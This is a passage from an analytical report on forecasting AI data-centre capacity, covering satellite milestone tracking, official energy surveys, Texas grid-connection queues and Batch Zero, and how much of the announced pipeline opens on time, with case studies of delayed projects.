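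A ratio from the database is less sensitive to missing sites, because they are missing from both U and K. It still doesn't represent the whole industry, because Epoch AI favours large, new campuses. Most of these are still growing, which tends to raise U/K. The database also leaves out projects that haven't started or lack a significant chance of completion, so a forecaster can't use it to calculate A/K.

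Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024, according to FAS, that analysts can learn little from satellite images about the type of chip, the number of chips or the power actually used. This seriously limits estimates of how much computing a company has, but it matters less for counting buildings and estimating their power capacity.

### Turning construction stages into opening dates

SynMax uses weekly satellite images to track three milestones at data-centre sites: land clearing, the first structures and the completion of construction. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* reports coverage of 886 campuses with 372 GW of capacity, including projects at every stage. These capacity figures are for facility power, so they have to be divided by PUE to be compared with IT power.

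SynMax predicts a project's opening date from the time that earlier projects took between milestones. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) describes measurements from 138 projects, with 9 GW of capacity, that were due to open in 2025. For a new project, SynMax applies the fastest, median and slowest of these times to get an earliest, a median and a latest opening date. Suppose that similar buildings took 8 to 20 months from first structures to opening, with a median of 12. A building whose first structures appeared in January 2026 would then have an earliest opening date of September 2026, a median of January 2027 and a latest of September 2027.

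In one case, a developer proposed to open a building labelled DC01 on 30 June 2026. SynMax observed land clearing on 3 September 2025 and the first structures six months later, on 3 March 2026, which left less than four months for the remaining work. The shell was still unfinished in late April, and SynMax's median estimate of the opening date was later than the developer's.

A newer version also uses the pace of work. According to SynMax's *The WPI Online Date Is Live*, the company moves the expected date earlier or later within the range based on each week's progress. At launch, it had such dates for about 8 GW of projects and could extend them to at least 22 GW of projects where it had seen land clearing in April 2025 or later.

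The approach depends on new projects taking about as long as old ones. SynMax found that the median time had fallen by five months in its 2025 data, so forecasts based on earlier projects would have been too late. Meta saved more time by installing chips in large fabric tents before the permanent buildings were ready. At Meta's fastest project, the first structures appeared eight weeks after land clearing. SynMax leaves such projects, and those with extreme delays, out of its medians.

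Leaving out unfinished projects can bias the durations in the opposite direction. A sample of only opened buildings lacks the slow ones still under construction, so the typical time looks too short. The bias is largest in a boom, when many projects are recent and only the quickest of them have had time to finish. Statisticians deal with this by keeping unfinished projects in the sample and recording the time each has taken so far as a minimum.

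Completed construction doesn't prove that a data centre is operating. SynMax argues that operation usually starts soon after completion, but Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, which suggests that the gap depends heavily on what counts as complete. SynMax has begun to fly drones with thermal cameras, which can detect heat from working equipment. Drone images can also show that listed start dates are too early. In December 2025 SynMax photographed two 30 MW Microsoft units in Ashburn, Virginia, and found construction still under way 18 days after their listed start date.

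SynMax sells these forecasts and has published its own test of them on 168 projects. An outsider can't fully repeat the test without buying the data, but can apply the same method to free Sentinel-2 images.

### Official statistics

The US government already publishes pipeline data for power plants. By law, plant owners must report to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency. They file Form EIA-860 every year, covering existing generators and those due to start within up to ten years, and Form EIA-860M every month, covering the status of new generators due within 12 months (Federal Register, 2025). EIA's *Preliminary Monthly Electric Generator Inventory* (2026) publishes the results for plants of 1 MW or more. An analyst with a few years of these files can see how often, and by how much, owners postpone start dates. Reporting takes owners little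 time. In an older edition of the instructions, EIA estimated 0.3 hours for each monthly filing.

The government doesn't even have a count of the data centres already operating. Aldern explains in *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* that federal surveys of electricity sales usually group them with other commercial or industrial customers. Researchers led from Harvard therefore had to map 403 large sites from their locations and footprints and estimate their power use. They attributed about 15% of Virginia's electricity sales to the sites they found there, while Dominion Energy, the state's largest supplier, put data centres at 28% of its own Virginia sales. These are shares of different totals, but the researchers included only large sites they could verify, so their figure is probably too low.

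EIA has tried to fill this gap before. In 2024 it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, who run a different kind of data centre, but stopped after two companies sued, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilot studies in March, covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC.

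On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872, for data centres with at least 1 MW of IT capacity. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would start in 2027, with about 1,400 respondents, each filing annually about the previous year. The proposal doesn't make clear whether respondents would have to answer, and EIA would publish only aggregate results. Comments are open until 26 January 2027.

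Such a survey would improve forecasters' estimates of K but would not measure U or A, because it concerns the energy use of existing sites. Its figure for K would also be out of date. If capacity grows by 34% a year, dividing current construction by last year's capacity overstates U/K by about a third.

*What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Senate voted in November for a bill under which utilities would report their sales to data centres separately. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that Congress passed the bill on 1 December. The sales figures, too, would describe sites that already draw power.

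Texas has come closer to surveying the pipeline itself. Its grid operator, ERCOT, sent more than 250 questions to the developers of over 400 data-centre projects and had answers for 95% of them by early December 2026. It will publish the totals, but each developer decides whether to release its own answers. By 3 December, developers had agreed to do so for only six projects, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thought developers were reluctant to reveal exact locations and offered to publish only the county.

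In an October 2026 filing about PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, the Energy Department argued for records closer to Form 860M. They would continuously track whether each project opens or is delayed, reduced or cancelled. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, explains that the department wants this tracking so that the cost of new power plants can be charged to the customers who cause it. If PJM published the records, forecasters could also use them to calculate how much of the pipeline opens on time. For now, anyone who wants a public list of unfinished data centres has to compile one.

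### A recipe for an indicator

A spreadsheet and free satellite images are enough for a basic version, which could cover one state, one company or all large AI sites.

1. Make a list of sites. Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) offers its data as a file that anyone may download and reuse with credit. Add sites from local news, permit databases and utility filings, and record the coordinates of each. Write down the rules for inclusion, such as a minimum of 50 MW, and don't change them later without recalculating the earlier figures.

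2. Give each building or phase its own row and its own stage: announced, permitted, land cleared, first structures, roof finished or operating. Note the evidence and its date. A single mistake here can matter a great deal: depending on whether two or four of Abilene's eight buildings were running in April 2026, its U/K was either 3 or 1.

3. Enter the capacity of each phase in IT power, with a low and a high estimate. If a source gives facility power, divide it by peak PUE. At a campus that will one day have 5 GW, only the phases where work has begun belong in U, and the rest belong in A.

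4. Remove duplicates by comparing coordinates, since names are unreliable. Abilene could appear on one list under Lancium, on another under Crusoe and on others under Oracle or OpenAI. A change of tenant should change the tenant's name in the row and leave the megawatts alone.

5. Estimate an earliest, a median and a latest opening date for each phase, counting from the last milestone observed. Take the durations from comparable projects, including those still unfinished. Then multiply each phase's capacity by its chance of opening before the forecast date, and add up the results. A 200 MW phase with a 50% chance of opening by December contributes 100 MW.

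6. Calculate K from the same list, with the same units and rules. Report U/K and A/K separately, and add an allowance for projects that aren't on the list yet.

7. Save a dated copy every month and never alter it. Two versions of Epoch AI's page give SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site 946 MW and 1,246 MW of IT power, enough to decide whether it or Amazon's New Carlisle is the world's largest. Without dated copies and notes, a reader can't tell whether the site grew or the estimate changed. If a site turns up late, add it to the current file and to a separate restated history, but keep it out of the old copies, because a forecaster at the time didn't know about it.

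After a year, the forecast in the oldest copy of the site list can be compared with the capacity that opened. If the forecast dates were well calibrated, about half of the phases should have opened by their median dates. The forecast's error can also be compared with that of a simple forecast that extended the previous year's growth. If the simple forecast was closer, the site list has not yet proved useful as a leading indicator.

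## What do requests for grid connections show?

A developer usually has to ask a utility for power long before it builds, so lists of these requests, called large-load queues, can reveal projects before they appear in satellite images. The queues also include bitcoin miners and factories, but data centres now dominate them. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), by the chief executive of the Texas grid operator, reports that ERCOT was tracking about 410 GW of requests on 26 March 2026, 87% of it for data centres. The grid's record demand at the time was 85.5 GW. Nobody expects Texas to build data centres that need several times that much power, so a forecaster has to decide which requests to count.

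### From an information form to a live connection

A Texas developer starts with the local utility that owns the power lines. Under the rules in force until mid-2026, a developer could join the queue just by filling out an information form, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). Engineers then study whether nearby lines and substations can carry the extra load and what upgrades they would need. ERCOT reviews these studies for users of 75 MW or more. The developer signs an interconnection agreement, pays towards the new equipment and waits for the utility to build it. Once ERCOT gives approval to energise, the site may draw power.

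Each step costs more than the last. Senate Bill 6, which Texas passed in 2025, sets a minimum fee of $100,000 for the study. According to Vegas, the terms that state regulators proposed in March 2026 would require a developer to prove that it controls the site and post security of $50,000 per megawatt before signing an intermediate agreement. Only 20% of that security would be refundable, and the developer would lose the right to any refund when it signed the full interconnection agreement.

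For a 1 GW campus, that means $100,000 for the study and $50 million for the agreement. The $50 million would stop a speculator who has only an option on some farmland, but it would be a small sum for a large technology company. Epoch AI's figures for the first two buildings at Abilene imply a capital cost of about $27 million per megawatt of facility power, so the security would add about 0.2%.

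Most Texas requests are still at the cheap end of this process. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the stages for April 2026:

| Stage | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 | 72% |
| Studies under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Further connection requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energise, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
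| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

Requests without studies, in the top row, also account for nearly all the recent growth. Early in 2026 the queue held 233 GW, including about 128 GW without studies, according to BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests*. By April the queue had grown by 213 GW, and requests without studies made up 193 GW of that growth. According to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*, ERCOT knows little more about many of these requests than their megawatts, timing and rough location, and sometimes it doesn't know where the site would connect to the grid.

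### Why one data centre can appear several times

A company that needs one data centre can request power in several places and build wherever it can get connected first. Suppose it wants 1 GW and applies at five sites, two in Texas and one each in Ohio, Virginia and Georgia. Its requests add 2 GW to the Texas queue and 5 GW to the four states' queues combined, but the company will build only 1 GW. If each grid study cost $100,000, all five would cost $500,000, which is little to pay for a better chance of opening a year earlier.

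Landowners and small developers add more requests. Many have no customer and don't intend to build. They want to secure a grid connection and sell the site to a company that can afford to build a data centre there. If three landowners are trying to sell to the same hyperscaler, their requests may all depend on a single project.

Senate Bill 6 requires large users to disclose duplicate requests. If a developer discloses five requests of 1 GW each, ERCOT can ask which of those projects the developer intends to build. Disclosure works less well when several developers are pursuing the same tenant, because they may not know about each other.

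### Did Senate Bill 6 shrink the Texas queue?

The law requires site control, the study fee and disclosure, and its curtailment terms oblige large users to cut their consumption when the grid is under strain. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) write in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis article, that speculative filings began to slow once Texas had these rules.

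ERCOT's queue of large-load requests kept growing, however, from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. ERCOT received 225 new requests in 2025. It received nearly 200 more in the first quarter of 2026, according to KERA News' *As data centers flock to Texas* (2026). ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) noted that cancellations reduced the queue slightly in February and early March. Then a wave of requests from a single utility, Oncor, pushed it above 410 GW, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026). By June ERCOT (2026) was tracking 474 GW.

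Knuhtsen and colleagues may still be right about the pace, since the queue grew by about 40 GW a month between November and late March and by about 20 GW a month from then until June. But it is too early to judge the law's effect, because its most expensive terms were not yet in place. Regulators published their proposal only in March 2026, and in November their staff were still asking for comments on a standard contract. Some developers may have hurried to file before the terms became stricter.

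### Batch Zero and the audit

A change in how ERCOT studies requests has revealed more about the queue than the fee has. ERCOT used to study projects one at a time, and each newcomer could invalidate its neighbours' results. In June 2026 regulators approved a combined study called Batch Zero, for which ERCOT sorts every request into one of three classes. ERCOT (2026) describes them in its monthly report:

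- Base load is the most mature. These projects have completed their studies and keep all the power they asked for.
- Studied load is far enough along for ERCOT to work out how much of the request the grid can reliably serve.
- Excluded load has to wait for a later batch.

A developer had to show site control, post financial security and sign a notarised attestation to qualify as studied load, according to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework*. A developer that qualifies may still receive less firm power than it wants. If the grid can guarantee only 200 MW to a 500 MW project, the developer can use the other 300 MW only by generating power on site or by agreeing to cut back whenever ERCOT requires it.

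In August, a second *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) gave a preliminary breakdown of about 498 GW of connection requests. About 274 GW had no study that would qualify it for Batch Zero. Another 20 GW had a qualifying study, but the developers had missed the deadline for submitting a computer model of how their sites would behave during grid disturbances. The remaining requests totalled about 205 GW.

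National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports ERCOT's latest sorting of connection requests, from September. ERCOT placed 66.4 GW in base load and 127.9 GW in studied load, and excluded 302.2 GW. The total of nearly 497 GW is 5.4 times the grid's record demand of 91.3 GW, set in July.

These classes are provisional. On 3 August the governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data-centre request. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that projects could lose access to the grid if they failed to disclose their owners, finances and water use. ERCOT paused both Batch Zero and approvals to energise data centres and crypto mines of 75 MW or more. It has since resumed the sorting, but warns in *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) that a project can still drop out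 if it fails verification. The audit reports are due on 10 December. As of 28 November, National Law Review had found no public notice that approvals to energise had restarted.

An excluded project may still be real. Jeff Billo, an ERCOT vice president, told its board that some requests might be speculative while others were stuck in a utility's backlog. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says some projects have met every requirement and have been waiting for years.

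### What happened when developers had to commit money

AEP Ohio, a utility that serves the fast-growing Columbus area, offers a clearer comparison of requests before and after a new rule. It stopped accepting new data-centre customers there in 2023, when, by its own count, developers had asked for about 30 GW. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators approved a special tariff for data centres above 25 MW. A new customer must pay for at least 85% of the power it reserves, for up to 12 years, even if it uses less. It must also show that it can afford these payments, and must pay an exit fee if it cancels. When AEP Ohio reopened the queue on these terms, requests came to about 13 GW.

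So the queue shrank by 57% once requests carried a long financial commitment. That is only a rough measure of how much of the queue was speculative. It is too high if some developers with real customers left because they had found power elsewhere during the two-year freeze or preferred a state with easier terms, as they probably did. It could also be too low, because some of the remaining 13 GW may never be built. The tariff is still a harder test than the Texas study fee, because its cost grows with the size of the request and continues for years. A developer that filed for five sites and won all five would owe five sets of minimum payments.

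### The record for power plants

Power plants also queue for connections, and their record goes back much further. *Queued Up* (2024), from the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that only 14% of the generating capacity that requested a connection between 2000 and 2018 was operating by the end of 2023. Developers had withdrawn most of the rest.

Applying that rate to the 474 GW in the Texas queue in June would give 66 GW, almost exactly ERCOT's base load. The match is probably a coincidence, because the two kinds of project fail for different reasons. A solar farm sells electricity on thin margins, so an unexpectedly large bill for grid upgrades can make it unprofitable. The same bill is a small part of the budget for a data centre full of AI chips, which should make completion more likely. But a data centre can often serve its users from any of several states, whereas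 a wind farm needs a windy site near a power line. Data-centre developers can therefore file more duplicate requests, which lowers the share of requests that lead to a finished project.

Timing also limits the comparison. Every project in the laboratory's data had at least five years to open, and some had more than twenty. Most of the Texas requests are less than two years old, so nobody can yet calculate an equivalent rate for them.

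### How ERCOT discounts the requests

ERCOT has its own reason to separate real projects from the rest, because Texans would pay for power lines to sites that never open. In 2025 it divided large projects into two groups, defined in its *2025 LTLF Report* (2025). "Contracts" are projects with a financial commitment and an agreement signed by all parties. "Officer letters" are requests that have no signed agreement but that an executive at the utility vouches for.

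For transmission planning, ERCOT counted contracts in full and cut the rest sharply. ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) gives the example of a 100 MW data centre that has only an officer letter:

100 MW × 55.4% × 49.8% = 27.6 MW

The 55.4% is the share of load in service by February 2025 among officer-letter projects of all kinds that were due to start in 2024. It resembles a realisation rate, though a generous one, because the utilities had already vouched for these projects and some had more than a year after their due date to open.

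The other factor, 49.8%, seems to measure how much of their approved power open data centres use, rather than the share of data centres that get built. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) lists operating data centres with approval for 2,805 MW that had never drawn more than 1,397 MW, which is also 49.8%. Some of them may still have been filling up with computers, and others may have asked for more power than they needed. A grid planner can sensibly apply this discount, but anyone counting data-centre capacity should not use it as a completion rate, because a half-used building still exists and can fill up later.

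ERCOT stopped using this approach in 2026, when new state requirements changed which projects it had to include. Its preliminary forecast in April put peak demand in 2032 at 368 GW, with over 250 GW of that from large projects. ERCOT itself considered this forecast unrealistic. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered regulators a choice between a discount based on how many earlier computing projects had opened on schedule and a forecast based on Batch Zero. ERCOT recommended Batch Zero, and in June the regulators told it to use the base-load class.

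By changing which step of the queue it counted, ERCOT removed about three-quarters of the large-project demand from its forecast. In July Vegas told state senators that demand could reach 175 GW by 2032, and E&E News' *Texas power demand could double with data center surge* reports that at least 65 GW of the increase would come from large projects. That 65 GW matches the base-load total at the time. In later years ERCOT will count only projects with a signed interconnection agreement that meets the new standards.

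### Speculation or scarcity?

Many people who study the Texas queue see it as a sign of excess. Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told BIC Magazine that the queue was behaving like a bubble. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the 410 GW in the queue as "phantom" demand. They put the total in all US queues at over 1,000 GW.

The consulting firm McKinsey agrees that many requests are speculative or duplicates, but it argues that the backlog isn't necessarily a sign of a demand bubble, according to ITPro's *Analysts ponder whether big tech is 'overbuilding' as AI infrastructure projects accelerate*. The company in the earlier example needs 1 GW however many applications it submits. If power becomes scarcer and waiting times lengthen, it may apply at ten sites instead of five, and its requests would double with no change in its demand for computing.

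McKinsey's argument about duplicates is sound, but it doesn't establish that the demand behind them is real. Landowners who file requests without a customer would also produce a long queue, even if every hyperscaler had already secured all the sites it wanted. Both explanations predict that developers will build only a small part of what they request. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to know how many separate customers the requests represent and what those customers have agreed to pay. The queue total includes neither, so an analyst can't use it to prove or rule out a coming glut.

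### Which step is worth counting?

A pipeline ratio can change greatly depending on which stage of the connection process is counted. In the April figures, the load of all requests not yet operating was about 75 times the operating load. Counting only projects that had met the further connection requirements or had approval to energise lowers the ratio to about 4. Both ratios are somewhat too high as measures of capacity, because ERCOT records operating sites by their highest observed use, and both include users other than data centres.

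The best step to count is a signed interconnection agreement, backed by money the developer cannot recover, for a project whose studies the grid operator has approved. Duplicate requests are expensive by that stage. Under the terms proposed in Texas, a company that signed for five 1 GW sites and built only one would forfeit $200 million on the other four.

A contract alone is weaker evidence. AEP Texas, a sister company of AEP Ohio, reported 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030. In April, only 31 GW across the whole Texas grid had met ERCOT's further connection requirements, gained approval to energise or started operating. At least 10 GW of AEP Texas's contracts must therefore have been for projects that had not reached any of these stages. The company also warned that the timing of its contracted additions depends on the power available.

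ERCOT's base load is close to the right standard, but it includes users that are not data centres and sites that already draw power, which belong in existing capacity. The rest belongs with announced capacity until construction begins. The 66.4 GW in this class is about as much as JLL counted under construction in all of North America in mid-2026, so adding it to a count of sites under construction would roughly double the total and count some projects twice. Approval to energise comes much later and is useful for forecasting the next few months. In April, only 3.2 GW had this approval but was not yet operating.

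Even a carefully filtered queue misses some real projects. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that hyperscalers and AI companies increasingly generate their own power on site because grid connections take too long. If a company never requests a connection for such a site, the site won't appear in any queue, so a forecaster also needs air-permit records and satellite images to find it.

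## How much of the pipeline opens on time?

A project can have land, power, permits and a construction crew and still open late. The realisation rate is the share of listed capacity that is operating by its scheduled date. A forecaster needs it to turn a pipeline ratio into a forecast. Publishers rarely report it, because measuring it requires saving a list, waiting, and then checking every site on it.

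### How long building takes

Epoch AI measures build times with three milestones. A site reaches the first when satellite images or permits show land clearing or construction. It reaches the second, first operation, at the earliest sign that it is drawing power or has a finished building with its cooling and power equipment in place. It reaches the third when the whole campus has 1 GW of facility power. The dates are approximate because evidence arrives irregularly, and a site's recorded capacity can jump from well below 1 GW to well above it.

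In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that data centres take 1 to 3.6 years to go from first construction to 1 GW. These estimates were largely projections, since Epoch AI expected the first sites to pass 1 GW only in 2026. The one-year figure was xAI's own plan for Colossus 2 in Memphis. That site took about 15 and a half months, counting from the end of February 2025, when Epoch AI's record of it begins, to mid-June 2026.

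Abilene was slower. Epoch AI's timeline shows 16 months from land clearing to the first working building, and another 13 months to 1 GW if the last two buildings opened around its estimated date of 1 November 2026. In *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centres and power projects, counts from September 2024, when the first walls went up. By that measure the first two buildings took 12 months, the fastest construction it had recorded. Crusoe started the next two in March 2025 and planned to finish them in a year, according to building permits. Cleanview found them still offline in June 2026, although Epoch AI estimates that they opened in late May.

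Opening a data centre takes much longer when measured from the land purchase, sometimes more than four years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. They recommend suspicion when an unknown developer announces a site in 2025 and promises to open it in 2026. Such a promise is believable only if crews started work well before the announcement.

### A list saved in September 2025

SynMax has published the most useful test so far of how much listed capacity opens on time. It used a list, saved on 8 September 2025, of 168 projects that the data vendor IIR Energy expected to be online by 30 June 2026. Of the 11 GW of capacity on the list, only half (5.5 GW) opened on time. Yet about 10 GW opened across the whole market, because 5.3 GW came from projects that SynMax added to its database after September.

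The two parts add up to 10.8 GW rather than 10, and rounding explains only some of the difference. The main result holds despite this discrepancy. Someone who had added up the list would have overestimated the total by only about 10%, despite being wrong about half the named capacity.

Correcting a forecast of total capacity for delays can make it less accurate unless the forecast also allows for unlisted projects. If a forecaster had known in September 2025 that half the listed capacity would be late, and had cut the forecast to 5.5 GW without allowing for unlisted projects, it would have been 4.5 GW too low.

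These errors won't always cancel out so closely. Few data centres go from bare land to operation in under ten months, so most of the 5.3 GW was probably under construction in September 2025, and a more thorough search would have found it. As trackers find more sites, omissions should shrink while delays continue, and totals not adjusted for delays will become too high.

SynMax also tested its own forecasts on the same list, and its "accuracy" figures need careful reading. They give the share of flagged projects that did turn out late:

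- Twelve projects, with 2.2 GW, had listed dates before SynMax's earliest estimate. Eleven of them were late, and the only exception was a 30 MW site. They slipped by an average of 282 days.
- Another 39 projects, with 3.3 GW, had dates between the earliest and median estimates. Of these, 31 were late, accounting for 79% of the capacity.
- SynMax's broadest group has 100 projects and 7.5 GW. It covers dates before the median estimate, apparently including those close to it. In this group 66 projects were late, with 69% of the capacity.

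Calling every project late would have been right for half the capacity, so SynMax's 69% was an improvement, and a listed date before its earliest estimate was an almost certain sign of delay. The unflagged projects may be more useful to a forecaster. If SynMax counts lateness the same way throughout, about 5.2 of the 5.5 late gigawatts were in the broadest flagged group, which leaves around 0.3 GW late among the other 3.5 GW. About 90% of the capacity whose listed date fitted the visible progress was therefore completed on time, though rounding in SynMax's figures means the share could be anywhere from 80 to 100%.

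SynMax sells these forecasts, and its test has other weaknesses. The benchmark dates are imprecise because data vendors usually report start-up only to the nearest quarter. SynMax also measured completed construction, so some sites may have counted as open before they ran any computers.

### Is half of 2026's capacity late?

Sightline Climate estimated in *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) that 30 to 50% of the 16 GW due in 2026 would be late, and this became the most widely repeated figure on delays. *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (Latitude Media, 2026) reports that the estimate covered about 140 large projects, a quarter of which had no disclosed power source.

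Sightline also counted 110 projects planned for 2025. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that 26% of them were late and 10% had quietly changed their target dates. Between 64% and 74% therefore kept their original dates, depending on how much those two groups overlap. That is better than SynMax's 50%, but SynMax measured megawatts, and a few late campuses with several hundred megawatts each can lower the share of capacity much more than the share of projects.

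Even the low end of Sightline's range, 8 GW, was above the nearly 6 GW that opened at its tracked sites in 2025. Wang told Axios that 2026 was on course to beat 2025's record. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace the reports of cancellations to a Bloomberg article of 1 April about imported electrical parts, after which other outlets misreported late projects as cancelled.

Knuhtsen and colleagues object mainly to the list. Sightline probably tracks large, publicly announced projects, they argue, and so picks up too many speculative campuses from inexperienced developers and too few ordinary ones from hyperscalers. By their count, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more under construction than the 5 GW in Sightline's worldwide total. They also give examples of announcements that could inflate a list:

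- Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026. Satellite images show no work there.
- APR Energy planned to start the first phase of a 400 MW Texas campus in early 2026 while it was still looking for a developer and a customer.
- Cloudburst planned 50 MW for 2026 at a 1.2 GW site in San Marcos, Texas. Some public estimates wrongly scheduled the whole 1.2 GW for that year.

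In the six months to June, their own forecasts for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for the North American total of hyperscalers' self-builds and by less than 5% for the colocation total. A stable forecast can still be wrong, and outsiders can't check the totals because the underlying data is sold. They also claim success for predicting that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026, but in June, with the year half over, that prediction could only be compared with CoreWeave's own guidance.

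Sightline and SemiAnalysis both thought most of the 11 GW without visible construction would miss 2026. Sightline included that capacity in its 2026 total and then called much of it late, whereas SemiAnalysis had expected such projects in 2028 or later from the start. This difference explains most of the gap between Sightline's "up to half is late" and SemiAnalysis's "almost nothing has changed".

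*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed* (Patrizio, 2026), published in July, attributes Sightline's figures to a firm called Currence. Currence is Sightline's new name, which its founders announced in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* (Zou and Taylor). The July article describes 5 GW as "currently under construction", but every figure matches Sightline's February outlook, including the 777 sites tracked, so the article neither independently confirms the outlook nor updates it.

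### What had opened by late 2026

Epoch AI's data allow a partial check. The individual sites in a September 2026 version of its power data add up to about 6.4 GW of IT power at the end of 2025 and 13.3 GW on 1 September 2026, so about 6.9 GW opened in eight months. Later updates for Abilene, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Meta's Prometheus bring the year's additions to about 7.8 GW by the end of November, or roughly 10 GW of facility power. Some opening dates are estimated from satellite images, but an error of a few weeks would hardly change the total.

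These sites hold less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, and the worldwide total also includes ordinary data centres. That total must therefore be well above 10 GW for 2026.

About 6.1 GW of the IT power opened between 24 February, when Sightline published its outlook, and 1 September. Because build times are a year or more, nearly all of it must already have been under construction in February. Sightline's count of 5 GW under construction for all of 2026 was therefore far too low as a measure of the industry. Its tracker had also recorded nearly 6 GW of openings worldwide in 2025, while JLL counted 9 GW in North America alone.

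SemiAnalysis was closer than Sightline on how much capacity the world would gain in 2026. The world added a record amount despite delays, and Sightline's 5 GW was far too low as a limit on new supply. The size of SemiAnalysis's correction is less certain because part of the gap comes from scope. Sightline tracks only sites above 50 MW announced since 2024, and many of the expansions in Epoch AI's data belong to older campuses.

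Sightline's narrower forecast, that 30 to 50% of the projects on its own list would be late, may still prove right. Nobody has published a site-by-site check of all 140, and the year has a few weeks left. One large project, the 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that Oracle will equip for OpenAI, shows why Sightline was doubtful. It was due in the second half of 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* (2026) reports that in early April crews had cleared only six of the ten building plots, and only one showed signs of construction. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. The companies involved denied any delay, but Epoch AI doesn't expect the full campus until late 2028.

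### How a project falls behind

Knuhtsen and colleagues used company statements and satellite images to trace how the schedule for a New Jersey data centre for the cloud company Nebius failed in small steps. In March 2025 the builder, DataOne, which had never built a data centre in the United States, promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. DataOne planned to save time with precast walls and prefabricated equipment.

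The shell went up quickly, but several suppliers delivered late. In June the companies moved the opening of the first capacity to August. In September a DataOne executive announced that the 50 MW building was almost ready, although satellite images showed chillers for only half of it. The first 25 MW came online around October. Workers were still installing the other chillers on 15 December, so only about 25 MW was running. The companies had promised 100 MW by the end of the year, which makes the realisation rate 25%.

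The first 50 MW was complete in January or February 2026. Construction took 10 or 11 months, which was fast for the industry but about half a year longer than the four months planned. The rest of the campus then ran into permit problems, and Epoch AI still put the site at 50 MW in July. DataOne plans to power the site with 400 MW of engines, but Cleanview reports that regulators had repeatedly blocked the air permit. If the project doesn't qualify as a minor source of pollution, the developer will need a permit that takes years to obtain.

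Construction trouble also delayed Core Scientific, a data-centre developer that had promised CoreWeave 250 MW across several sites by the end of 2025. Its campus in Denton, Texas, needed new permits after an expansion and a new design for Nvidia's latest racks. Bad weather caused further delays, and Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer did too. They warned clients after an October image showed several buildings without chillers. Denton had 67 MW at the end of 2025 and 262 MW by early July 2026, according to Epoch AI's data, so a forecaster who assumed the missing capacity would never open would have been wrong within months.

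Permits can cause much longer delays than late equipment, as at Project Jupiter, a campus planned for Oracle and OpenAI in New Mexico. The developer proposed two gas-fired power systems, each with an emissions limit just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a stricter review. State officials found that the systems could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The developer withdrew its plan for turbines in April 2026 and applied to use fuel cells instead. But the fuel cells also need gas, and in March the State Land Office had refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land. Federal regulators then opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues had already moved their estimate for first power to 2029.

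Local opposition slowed that project at every stage, but it more often stops proposals that exist only on paper. Knuhtsen and colleagues counted at least 12 states with bills to freeze data-centre construction in April 2026, and they recorded no advanced projects in the places where freezes had taken effect. In Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide freeze, developers had planned less than 5 MW.

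Equipment shortages affect inexperienced builders most. Most critical electrical parts take over a year to arrive, and one component of large transformers takes three to five years. Hyperscalers order early and pay deposits to hold their place, while smaller firms with less capital wait. CBRE (2026) found a similar pattern in Europe. At midyear it cut its forecast of new supply for 2026 by 35 MW, about 5%, and attributed the delays to a few providers with little experience. Some projects from established operators were ahead of schedule.

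A forecaster can use these cases to sort planned projects by how likely they are to open on time. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest phase once it has two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a definite power source and approved permits. Orders for equipment with long lead times are further evidence, because they require a deposit. The Nebius project lacked a permit for on-site power, so even a finished shell was weak evidence that the whole campus would be completed.

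### Five forecasts for 1 GW

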